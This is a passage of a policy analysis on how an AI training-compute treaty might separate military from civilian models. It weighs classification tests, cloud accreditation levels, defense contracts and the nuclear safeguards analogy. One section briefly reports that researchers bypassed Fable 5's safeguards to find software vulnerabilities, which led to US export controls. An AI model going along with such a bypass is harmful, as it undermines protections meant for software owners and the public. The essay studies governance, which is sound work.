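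The design test also needs a list of military functions, and there is no agreed list for AI models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have added an entry for model weights to the US control list, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. The munitions list, a separate US list for defense articles, has one way to reduce disputes over design. When an item fits several entries, exporters should use an entry that names it before a "specially designed" catch-all, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2022). A treaty could likewise name particular models, but negotiators would have to update the list with every release.

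### Descent from a civilian base model

A treaty could give each version the status of the base model it came from. The closest existing rule is in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, under which a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run. Any later work on the model by the developer, or by others on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, before or after release. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

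The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Duties such as risk assessment and documentation therefore continue without a break. If the same rule applied to military versions, any government version that C trained itself would count as a civilian model, however specialised. C couldn't make it a military model by adding a little classified data or lowering the refusal rate.

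The rule has two weak points. Distillation is still a hard case, because if C trained a new military model on M's answers, the model would get many of its abilities from M but its weights would not descend from M's. A version's status also depends on who modified it, because the Commission applies a different rule when someone other than the original developer does the work. The Commission would decide case by case who had done it, and control over the weights may be an important factor. If C's engineers fine-tuned a copy of M inside a military data centre, C would have done the training, but the Pentagon would control the copy.

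### The amount of further training

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of the modified model, with legal duties of its own, if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same figure and describes such cases as exceptional. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says the threshold never applies to the original developer.

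The Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model's generality, capabilities or risks significantly, in ways that the original developer could not have foreseen. It set the threshold as a share because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications are large enough to meet it today and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

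If a modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold. For the most advanced models, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. M took 10^27 operations, so its normal threshold would be a third of that, about 3.3 × 10^26, which is a hundred times higher.

| Further training on M | Example treaty's limit of 10^26 | If company C does it | If another firm does it and knows M's total | If another firm does it and can't find out M's total |
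|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | Under | Same model | Same model | Firm becomes a provider |
| 2 × 10^26 operations | Over | Same model | Same model | Firm becomes a provider |
| 4 × 10^26 operations | Over | Same model | Firm becomes a provider | Firm becomes a provider |

Whether a contractor that spent 10^25 operations adapting M for the army had legal duties could thus depend on whether C had told it the size of M. A contractor that knew M's size and spent 2 × 10^26 operations would break the example treaty's limit without creating a new model under the Commission's terms. C itself could double M's training computation and still have the same model under those terms. The chart for Grok 4 suggests that xAI did this with its own model.

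A one-third rule would also leave the most room to modify the largest models. For M, it would allow an outsider more than three times the computation that the example treaty permits for an entire training run. The rule would be a poor way to detect the changes that military customers want, since a developer can make a model refuse less often or teach it to read intelligence reports with far less than a third of the original computation.

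### Similarity of capability

Under a capability test, two versions count as the same model if they perform about equally well on agreed tests, regardless of who trained them or why. No law applies exactly this test to military versions. The AI Act instead compares models with the frontier, defining high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models. US export rules come closer, because their release for software with the same function and performance compares two particular products.

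The European Commission already gives a model's abilities more weight than its training computation in some cases. It does not classify a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech as general-purpose, even though the computation alone would suggest it was. A developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can also submit benchmark results to argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the developer must prove this.

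The Commission holds that a model with dangerous abilities keeps its classification even if the developer has added safeguards to reduce the risk. A treaty that followed this approach would test a model's abilities with its safeguards removed and its refusals bypassed. Two versions that differed only in what they refused would then count as the same.

The result of a capability test depends heavily on which abilities negotiators choose to measure. M and its government version would probably score alike on mathematics and programming but differently on questions about classified intelligence reports. The government might not let an outsider see the intelligence questions. Wang and colleagues add that benchmark scores are often a weak guide to performance on real tasks. M could also drop out of the top class a few years after release without any change to its weights, because the Commission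 expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise.

### Model M under the five tests

The table assumes that C fine-tuned its government version with 10^25 operations for intelligence and planning work, and that only the armed forces use that version.

| Test | Base model M | Government version | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive military purpose | Civilian | Military | Who the customers are |
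| Special design | Civilian | Probably military | What C built it for, as recorded at the time |
| Descent | Civilian | Civilian | Which pretraining run it came from |
| Further training | Far over the limit | Not a new model, and under the limit | 1% of M's training computation |
| Capability | Civilian | Probably civilian | Which abilities the tests measure |

So C could truthfully tell the defense ministry that it had built a military product, and an inspector that it had only made a small change to M. If the treaty didn't specify a test, C and its government could use whichever one suited them for each duty.

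Some of these results are easier to change than others. A single sale to a city police department would make the government version civilian under the purpose test. C could weaken the case for special design by planning from the start to offer the same version to banks and documenting that plan. If the defense ministry hired a separate firm for the fine-tuning, the one-third rule would apply to that firm, but a firm working on C's behalf would be treated like C itself. The result under the descent test is the hardest for C to change because it depends on a pretraining run that C has already completed.

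The government version needs no exemption from the treaty's limit on training. Whether it counts as civilian or military would matter for duties that apply after training, such as testing, reporting and inspection, and for any attempt to extend the military exemption back to the pretraining run.

### Models that move from a defense project to the public

A company could also build a model for defense first and later supply it to civilian customers. No frontier model is publicly known to have begun as a defense project, though some have gone to a restricted group of customers first. According to Harris and Cho, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026, two months before it released a model of the same class to the public.

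Suppose a defense ministry trains its own model with 10^27 operations under the military exemption, and years later lets C adapt it for the public with another 10^25. The tests that were strict for C's government version are lenient here. If versions inherit the status of their base model, the public version is military and therefore exempt. C's additional training is far below both the treaty's limit and the one-third threshold, so a test of further training doesn't cover the public version either. Under the design test, the public version might keep its military label because the ministry's documents would show that it built the model for war.

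Only the purpose and capability tests give the expected answer. The model stops being exclusively military when the public starts using it, and its abilities match those of large commercial models. But training has finished by then, so a limit on training can no longer prevent anything, although the developer can still fulfil a duty to assess risks at the first public sale. Negotiators who wanted to use descent as a test would have to let a version inherit civilian status from its base model, but not military status.

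EU law offers a partial answer on who should be responsible. When a model reaches the EU inside another company's product, the European Commission normally treats the model's original developer as the provider. If the developer has clearly ruled out distribution in the EU, the company that brings the product to market is the provider instead. A treaty could likewise hold the company that first offers a military model to civilians responsible for it. C would then have to account for 10^27 operations that it did not carry out, and it would need the ministry's records to do so.

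The developer's intentions at the start matter too. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which may be before training ends. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before pretraining begins. A treaty could similarly require developers to declare whether they plan any civilian release. This would identify planned releases, but not those a ministry decides on later.

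### The June 2026 controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The United States has treated two commercial models as controlled items. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards.

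Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

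The government acted on a report that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). If they were right, a control based on capability should have covered the competing models too.

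The letter cited two legal grounds: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule for exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' reported offensive abilities give the worry about foreign intelligence services a factual basis. But it says that using these grounds for a worldwide requirement, covering every foreign person whatever their country or purpose, is unprecedented.

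According to Mayer Brown, this would also be the first time the Commerce Department had treated a model itself as controlled technology. Earlier US policy had dealt with weights or source code. The department had long held that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the technology, because the weights stay with Anthropic. The department could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation. An early analysis in Lawfare, written before the legal basis was public, found the framework at least plausible on its face.

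Commerce began easing its restrictions on 26 June. It allowed certain trusted partners and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a license, but did not mention Fable 5. For a few days, selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, while the public could not use the safer Fable 5. Since both have the same underlying model, the department was distinguishing between customers rather than models.

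The US lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised to work with the government on future releases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. So a classifier and a set of promises were enough to get the controls lifted. The Commission, by contrast, would not let a developer use safeguards to escape a classification.

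None of the five tests explains the order. The letter named two products without placing them in a category on the control list or explaining what military intelligence work they made possible. It also didn't make the models military. The export rules cover many goods because they have both civilian and military uses, and the government's stated concern was what foreigners might do with these two models. A treaty that treated "export-controlled" as "military" would have exempted Fable 5, a chatbot for the general public, for 18 days.

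The episode shows a risk in any treaty that would let each government classify its own models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so. Under a treaty that accepted national classifications, a government could move a commercial model in or out of the exempt category just as quickly, and other countries would have no published standard they could use to challenge the decision.

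## Could the security levels of government clouds mark the boundary?

A treaty could count a copy of a model as military if it ran on a classified network that the government had accredited, and as civilian otherwise. Accrediting a network takes longer than putting a commercial model under control, which the US Commerce Department did to Fable 5 with a single letter. Officials have to clear the building and the staff, check the system against a long list of requirements and accept the remaining risk in writing.

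### What each Impact Level requires

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the Pentagon's rules for Impact Levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), which covers the whole department. A service's level depends on how sensitive its information is and how much harm would follow if someone leaked it, altered it or made it unavailable. The guide has four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. An earlier scale had six, but DISA merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4 without renumbering the rest, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

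| Level | Data | Separation from other customers | Provider's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and low-risk unclassified information | The public may use the same cloud | Basic background check, any nationality |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information and similar mission data | Strong virtual separation, but shared hardware is allowed | US persons with a moderate-risk check |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government | US persons, with a deeper check for anyone who can reach customer data |
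| 6 | Classified information up to secret | A closed environment on dedicated hardware in a cleared facility | US citizens with at least a secret clearance |

Controlled unclassified information is material that isn't secret but that a law or government policy requires officials to protect.

Approval takes two steps. First, DISA grants a provisional authorization to a particular cloud service, not to the company that runs it. From level 4 upwards, some part of the department normally has to sponsor the service, an accredited outside firm tests it, and DISA reviews the results before its authorizing official signs. Second, an official at the office that wants to use the service accepts the remaining risk by issuing an authority to operate. At level 6, a separate agency that handles industrial security must also clear the provider's facilities.

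The Defense Department bases its Impact Levels on a civilian scheme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses cloud services for the whole federal government against standard sets of security controls called baselines. A service that meets the Moderate baseline automatically qualifies for level 2. For level 4, the department adds its own requirements to the Moderate or High baseline, and for levels 5 and 6 it adds them to the High baseline. FedRAMP's baselines don't cover classified information, and the Impact Levels are specific to the Defense Department.

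### What "Impact Level 7" means

The May 2026 agreements cover levels 6 and 7, but DISA's January 2025 guide has no level 7. The guide covers information only up to secret and leaves anything higher to other policies, noting that the intelligence agencies offer approved cloud services for information above secret. The Department of War's release announcing the agreements mentions level 7 but doesn't define it.

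Reporters have explained the term in different ways. DefenseScoop took it to mean top secret and similar material, while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) mentions only "highly restricted data". The German broadcaster DW reported that levels 6 and 7 both handle information up to secret, which would make level 7 redundant. Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that Oracle, one of the eight companies, lists its services at levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and names top secret environments separately.

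So "Impact Level 7" is most likely shorthand for top secret clouds that other rules govern. A treaty that exempted models at "Impact Level 6 and above" would refer to levels above 6, which DISA's public guide doesn't define. If a classified document does define them, the other parties to the treaty couldn't read the definition.

### The case for using accreditation

A company can write in a contract that a model is for defense, but it can't award itself a level 6 authorization. According to DISA, an outside provider can't normally obtain one before it wins a contract, because the government can't clear its facilities without a contract. The provider's senior managers also need clearances, and at least five of its staff must have passed the most thorough background investigation. Faking all this would take the cooperation of several offices, and each would leave dated paperwork.

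The test also avoids some of the arguments that the other classification tests cause, because an inspector would only need to know where a copy runs and whether the approval is valid. Nobody would have to examine the weights, determine the developer's intent, or agree on a list of military abilities. State agencies that buy Claude for Government would stay on the civilian side.

### Military work on unclassified networks

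Under this test, GenAI.mil would count as civilian because it runs at level 5, although officers use it for planning and logistics. DISA's guide provides for such work on unclassified clouds, since the data it allows at level 4 include information used "in direct support of military or contingency operations". The Air Force's own chatbot, NIPRGPT, also handled controlled unclassified information, and the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ* said staff could use it for operational purposes.

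Some negotiators might accept this result because it keeps the exemption narrow. But if only classified networks were exempt, a defense ministry would have a reason to move ordinary office work onto them, and DISA's description of level 6 includes sensitive unclassified data as well as secret material. The ministry could make a logistics chatbot count as military by moving it to a classified network.

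According to Federal News Network, the Pentagon plans to extend GenAI.mil to levels 6 and 7, which would put the platform on both sides of the boundary. An analyst could then ask the same model the same question on two computers, one on each side, and the treaty would cover only one of the answers.

### Civilian work on classified networks

The test would also misclassify some civilian use as military. Level 6 services may serve federal agencies outside the Defense Department if those agencies connect to the secret-level network. DISA's example of a cloud shared across the government is one used by DISA and the State Department, though DISA doesn't tie the example to any one level. A diplomat who used a model at level 6 to summarise secret cables about a trade dispute would be using a "military" copy.

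A treaty could limit the exemption to military users on accredited networks. That would exclude diplomats, but inspectors would again need evidence about customers and their work, which the accreditation test was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Accreditation covers the network, not the model

Impact Levels grade information and the systems that hold it. Before a level 4 or 5 award, DISA's reviewers check, among other things, where the data centres are, who manages them, how users log in and whether the service can keep working without the internet. The listed points don't include who trained a model, how much computation that took or what customers will ask it to do. The guide also has a section on supply-chain risk, which might cover a supplier's identity, but knowing whether a supplier can be trusted doesn't establish whether its model is civilian.

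The Air Force based the authority to operate for its chatbot, NIPRGPT, on security controls and the protection of controlled information, so the approval would fit any language model its engineers installed behind those protections.

At level 6, DISA expects a provider's infrastructure to be "an exact or close copy" of its commercial offering. It says the service is not "commercially available" only because the hardware is dedicated to government customers. DISA's guide is about cloud infrastructure, so it doesn't prove that the AI models match. But the system is designed to bring commercial technology onto secret networks with few changes, so it is a poor way to show that the technology there differs from the commercial version.

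The same is true at level 5. Google put Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the name of a commercial model, on GenAI.mil in late April 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks*. The platform's security level would not help determine whether the military and commercial versions had the same weights.

### Other countries' security levels

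Each government decides what is classified, and the levels differ between countries. Britain sorts all government information into three tiers, called official, secret and top secret. The lowest covers most routine public business, so in the broadest sense a British tax office handles "classified" information. Until 2014 Britain also had a scale called Impact Levels, which ran from 0 to 6. Its level 6 corresponded to top secret, while the American level 6 only goes up to secret.

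The EU and NATO each use four classification grades, the lowest of which is "restricted". The United States has no equivalent, and its lowest grade is "confidential". A European army running a chatbot on a network for restricted information could claim the exemption, while an American unit doing the same work at level 5 could not. The EU separately certifies the security of cloud services and other technology at three assurance levels, "basic", "substantial" and "high". These rate how well a product resists attack, whoever the customer is, so they are closer to FedRAMP's baselines than to a military classification.

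Negotiators could partly solve this by setting a common floor, such as "secret or above". Allies already agree on which of their grades correspond, because they share secrets. The United States and China have no such arrangement, and either could put a data centre above the floor on its own. DISA's revisions to the American requirements take effect on publication, apart from transition periods for existing services, and the Pentagon's chief information officer can waive the rule that a service must be authorized before a contract is awarded.

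### How fast approvals now come

The argument that nobody can fake accreditation quickly was stronger a few years ago. *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, in The Indian Express, reports that newer AI suppliers say the military now brings them onto secret and top secret systems in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer. The longer figure matches Microsoft's experience with GPT-4. The shorter one is the suppliers' own claim, and they benefit from a reputation for being easy to install. ChatGPT's slow arrival on GenAI.mil, which is only a level 5 platform, suggests that not every supplier moves that fast.

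The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has also announced a trial of contracts that would speed up security clearances for startups, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*. The solicitation was still being planned, so the trial has no results yet.

The difference matters for model M, the invented example, which company C trains in about 234 days. With an 18-month wait, C would have to apply about ten months before training began to have approval on the day training ended. With a three-month wait, it could apply when training was more than half finished. Shorter waits clearly benefit the military, but they also make it easier to obtain an accredited copy mainly for its legal status.

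### Model M on three networks

Suppose the example treaty adopted the accreditation test. C offers M to the public from its own servers and installs the government version on two military networks, one at level 5 and one at level 6. A civilian agency also uses the level 6 service.

| Copy | Network | User | Status under the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model M | C's commercial servers | The public | Civilian |
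| Government version | Level 5 | Armed forces | Civilian |
| Government version | Level 6 | Armed forces | Military |
| Government version | Level 6 | Diplomats | Military |

The test classifies every copy, though it gets two of the four wrong if the treaty is meant to exempt military use. It does not classify the training run that produced them, a single run of 10^27 operations that C carried out before any of the copies existed. If a single level 6 installation made the whole run military, one approved copy would exempt a model that the public also uses. If the public copy made the run civilian, the accreditation would have no effect on the training limit.

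Negotiators could instead apply the test to the place of training. C trained M in an ordinary data centre, so the run would be civilian and ten times over the limit. The answer is clear and would hold for most commercial models as companies train them today. But the exemption would then depend on the building. A government could get a large run exempted by accrediting a data centre for it, and the finished weights would be no different if they later left the site.

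Accreditation would identify small runs most reliably. If C fine-tuned M on classified text, it would have to use an accredited facility, and there would be good reason to call that run military. But such a run could be far below the example treaty's limit, in which case it wouldn't need the exemption.

### What the records could still contribute

Accreditation records are more useful as evidence than as a definition of the boundary. The Defense Department lists the cloud services that hold a provisional authorization. A provider must tell its government customer every physical location where data might be stored, and update the list when it adds one. It must also disclose any other companies' cloud services that its service depends on, and give six months' notice of a possible change of ownership. These records could help a treaty body establish where copies of a model might be, who runs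 the hardware and when each site came into service.

Usage logs could add to this. Unless a contract says otherwise, the provider owns the records of customer access and of the capacity its service needs. These records might show roughly how much computing a classified service used, which could help distinguish a site that runs models to answer questions from one that trains them. However, the government would have strong reasons to withhold the records.

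The records would be more useful for disproving a claim than for proving one. If a government said that C's model was being used for secret work on a particular commercial cloud, and that cloud wasn't authorized for secret data, the claim would be doubtful. An authorization would show that the network was allowed to hold secrets, but not that the model was there or that C had no civilian customers for it elsewhere.

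A service missing from the department-wide catalogue may still be approved for military use, because a part of the armed forces can approve a service for its own use without listing it there. DISA's guide doesn't cover clouds above secret, which are probably the ones that the May agreements call level 7. A treaty would have to oblige governments to declare every approval, since their existing procedures don't make all of them public.

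## Could a defense contract exempt a frontier training run?

A government could exempt a training run from the treaty by signing a contract, without accrediting a data centre. Suppose the example treaty exempts military training runs and lets each government decide which runs are military. Company C wants to train model M with 10^27 operations, ten times the limit. Its government signs a contract that describes M as a defense project, then tells the other parties that the run is exempt. C trains M in its usual data centre, with its usual staff and general data, and delivers a copy to the defense ministry. A few weeks later, it offers M to the public. Alternatively, C reserves M for the ministry and sells a successor built on the same weights.

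C would gain a model ten times over the limit that binds its rivals, and its government would gain a strong military model and a stronger national industry. Other countries would see only that a contract existed, and they probably couldn't read it.

### The timing of the contract

C's run lasts about 234 days. At a steady pace it passes the limit of 10^26 operations after about 23 days, so the date of the contract matters a great deal.

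C has its best case for an exemption if the contract is signed before the run, because the records then show that the ministry ordered a model before training began. But such a contract is easy to write. The Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements were meant to "improve military advantage", a purpose that would fit almost any capable language model.

If the ministry signs on day 100, C has already carried out about 4.3 × 10^26 operations for commercial reasons, roughly four times the limit. The parties couldn't fix this by splitting the run into civilian and military parts, because M needs both. It might also be hard to establish when the run gained a military purpose. The Pentagon blacked out its descriptions of the items it added to the 2025 agreements, so an outsider could learn the date of an amendment without learning whether it paid for a training run.

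A government could also wait until C had finished training M, then argue that the run was exempt because its army uses M. A use-based exemption invites this argument, so C could train first and look for a military sponsor later. Its government would have a strong reason to provide one, because otherwise it would have to admit that it had let a company break the treaty.

### The cost to the government

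Earlier estimates put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers rarely publish exact figures. C uses 100,000 chips for 234 days, or about 562 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the computing for M costs roughly $1.1 billion, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

| Computation | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
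| 10^25 operations (government version of M) | 5.6 million | $11 million |
| 10^26 operations (the treaty's limit) | 56 million | $112 million |
| 1.8 × 10^26 operations | 100 million | $200 million |
| 10^27 operations (M) | 562 million | $1.1 billion |

The Pentagon's four prototype agreements of 2025 had ceilings of $200 million each. Even if the Pentagon had spent all $800 million on computing, it would not have paid for M. The roughly $2 million it committed to OpenAI at signing would have covered about 0.2% of the cost. So nobody could plausibly present those contracts as payment for a run of M's size. But one contract spent to its ceiling could buy a run almost twice as large as the example treaty allows, and computation tends to get cheaper as chips improve.

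The contract price matters only if the treaty bases the exemption on payment. C expects to earn its money back from the public, so it would gladly pay for the run itself in return for the exemption. If the government's word is enough to exempt a run, a one-dollar contract would do. A treaty could prevent this by exempting a run only if the government pays for all of it. Exempting M would then cost the government at least $1.1 billion, which is only about a thousandth of a Pentagon budget that The Intercept puts at nearly a trillion dollars. C could also quietly return some of the money by charging the ministry less for other work.

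A government might order a run instead of paying for it. The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic was about access to an existing model, not training a new one. If a government ordered C to train M, C could say it had no choice, and the government could cite the order as proof of military need.

### Whether any known case comes close

No publicly known defense contract has paid for the pretraining of a frontier model. The published passages of the 2025 agreements mention refining frontier models but don't order a new one. The Pentagon's plan for training on classified data would also start from existing models.

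The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission comes closer in one respect, because it brings together government computing and AI companies. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The order directs the department to build a platform from the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and secure cloud services, with enough capacity for large-scale model training, and calls for policies on commercialising the results. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

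The Energy Department also looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and the order lists national security among the mission's aims. A government that wanted to shelter a training run could therefore carry it out on such a platform and call it defense work. Nothing public suggests that anyone has trained a commercial frontier model this way, and the mission's stated goals are mostly scientific. But the lack of cases is weak evidence that sheltering wouldn't happen under a treaty, because no treaty limits training today and so no company has anything to gain from a military label.

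### M with and without a release rule

Without a rule on later sales, C can train M under the exemption, sell it to the public, and never have to count any of the 10^27 operations against the limit.

Now suppose the exemption ends when C offers M commercially. The 10^27 operations count from that day, which puts C's country at ten times the limit, perhaps years after the run. The rule can't undo the training, so it works mainly as a deterrent, and only if the penalty for the country exceeds the value of the sales.

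C could also profit from M by distilling it into a smaller model, or by using it to generate synthetic training text and mixing that with ordinary data to train a new commercial model. Suppose M has 2 trillion parameters, as before, and generates 10 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 4 × 10^25 operations. Training a new model with 500 billion parameters on that text takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25. The total is 7 × 10^25, below the limit even if the treaty counts both steps. The new model would probably be weaker than M, but it could be stronger than anything C could have trained from scratch under the limit.

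A rule about releasing M wouldn't cover this, because M's weights would never leave the ministry's side of the boundary. Negotiators could extend the rule to any commercial model that learns from M's outputs. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, international staff could look at the training data of monitored runs, subject to restrictions, and might find text that M had written. But they might not recognise it, because nothing in ordinary prose reliably identifies the model that wrote it.

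C could also use M only inside the company. Pistillo calls this internal deployment and notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Some internal models may never be released. One of the main uses of internal models is research on the next model, and Anthropic already uses existing Claude models to help develop new ones. An exempt M could write code, design experiments and check results for a commercial successor that contains none of M's weights or text.

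Finally, C's engineers would learn from a run of 10^27 operations which mixtures of data work, which designs fail at large scale and how to keep 100,000 chips working together. If the same people then trained a commercial model within the limit, they could use that knowledge to get more out of every operation. A ministry could require separate teams, but C would then have to keep its most experienced staff away from its main business.

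| What C does after the exempt run | No release rule | Selling M ends the exemption | Rule also covers versions of M and models trained on its outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells M | Allowed | Breach | Breach |
| Sells a version of M with 10^25 operations of further training | Allowed | Breach only if the version counts as M | Breach |
| Sells a smaller model trained on M's outputs | Allowed | Allowed | Breach |
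| Uses M in-house to help build a commercial model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lets the same engineers build a commercial model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A stricter rule could prohibit C from using M internally. But no workable rule could stop C's engineers from using what they learned by training M, so the most a treaty could do is make exempt runs rare.

### Paragraph 14 of the nuclear safeguards agreement

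Nuclear law has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires those countries to accept safeguards (declarations and inspections) on all nuclear material in peaceful activities. The treaty doesn't prohibit other military uses of nuclear material, as Mayhew (2023) explains in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*. The main example is a submarine reactor, which runs on enriched uranium. Highly enriched uranium can also be used in a bomb, and inspectors can't follow a submarine to sea.

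The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, dealt with this in paragraph 14 of its standard safeguards agreement, known as INFCIRC/153. The text is in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). A government that wants to take material out of safeguards for a permitted military use must go through several steps:

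1. It tells the agency about the activity. It makes clear that the use breaks no promise to keep that material peaceful, and that the material will not go into nuclear weapons in the meantime.
2. It makes an arrangement with the agency that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. It keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports.
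4. It accepts safeguards again "as soon as the nuclear material is reintroduced into a peaceful nuclear activity".

The agency's agreement covers only timing, procedure and reporting, and must come "as promptly as possible". The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it.

The agency's director general had proposed that each arrangement require approval from its Board of Governors, which is made up of selected member states. According to Mayhew, the drafting committee objected because the treaty permitted such uses. The committee wanted quick decisions and didn't want one country to block another's submarines simply because it disliked them. Whether the Board must approve an arrangement is still disputed.

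Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, argues in *The Australia-UK-U.S. Submarine Deal* (Rockwood, 2021) that paragraph 14 does not exempt everything military. The negotiators agreed that enrichment and reprocessing "are not intrinsically military", so a country can't take those steps out of safeguards by saying that the product is for a submarine. They also changed the draft so that countries couldn't argue that material set aside for the military when it was produced had never been under safeguards. Even fuel that one country's navy gives to another's must go through the paragraph 14 procedure.

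Paragraph 14 has had little use. Canada invoked it in the late 1980s for a submarine project that it then abandoned. No country had concluded an arrangement under the paragraph by November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*.

### The dispute since AUKUS

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a security pact whose first project was to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Their reactors are to use weapons-grade uranium. A workshop that China organised in Vienna estimated the total at four tonnes, enough for 160 bombs, according to a summary in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2024). China opposes AUKUS, but the figure of 160 follows from the IAEA's own standard of 25 kilograms per weapon.

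Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, worried in *Why the AUKUS Submarine Deal Is Bad for Nonproliferation* (Acton, 2021) about the next country to use the naval reactor exemption, not that Australia would build a bomb. Safeguards deter cheating only if other governments are willing to punish it, and they are less willing when punishment looks like a double standard. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to build naval reactors. If it later withdrew uranium from safeguards, it could cite Australia as a precedent. Acton thought the reply that Australia is not Iran was fair but largely irrelevant.

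He proposed that Washington and London publish criteria that any country would have to meet, such as accepting the agency's stronger inspection rules, fueling its submarines with low-enriched uranium, promising not to enrich uranium itself, and putting spent fuel back under safeguards as soon as it leaves the reactor. Rockwood proposed a simpler check, changing the names of the countries and asking whether the arrangement is still acceptable.

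The AUKUS governments reply that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that paragraph 14 exists to cover them. Australia will receive its fuel in complete, welded power units and will neither enrich nor reprocess uranium, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. In its *Agenda item 11* (2026) statement to the Board in June, the mission said that consultations were continuing and that the director general would send the finished arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action", wording that does not commit the Board to a vote. In September, Britain dismissed China's objections as politically motivated and defended the agency's right to negotiate in confidence in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026).

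South Korea was the next country to seek an arrangement. The United States approved its submarine plan in November 2025, and South Korea held its first technical talks with the agency on 8 October 2026. At the Board meeting on 18 November, China's ambassador said that all member states should decide how the agency monitors the fuel. The State Department answered that the agency already has authority to negotiate, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*.

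South Korea's plan would fail at least two of Acton's other criteria. He wanted a nuclear-weapon state to supply the finished fuel, but South Korea intends to make its own from imported low-enriched uranium. He also wanted 25 years to have passed since any special report on the country's compliance. Rauf (2026) notes in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* that the agency's director general reported in 2004 that South Korea had failed to declare enrichment and plutonium experiments. South Korea would therefore not meet this criterion until 2029.

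This fits Acton's prediction that others would follow Australia, but AUKUS can't have been the only cause. Brazil's submarine programme is older than the pact, and South Korea commissioned a feasibility study in 2017. No country has yet used a submarine as cover for a bomb. So far, the only damage has been a dispute over who may interpret the rule, 54 years after the agency published it. China's workshop ended with a list of open questions, including who defines a "non-proscribed military activity".

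### Pretraining as the equivalent of enrichment

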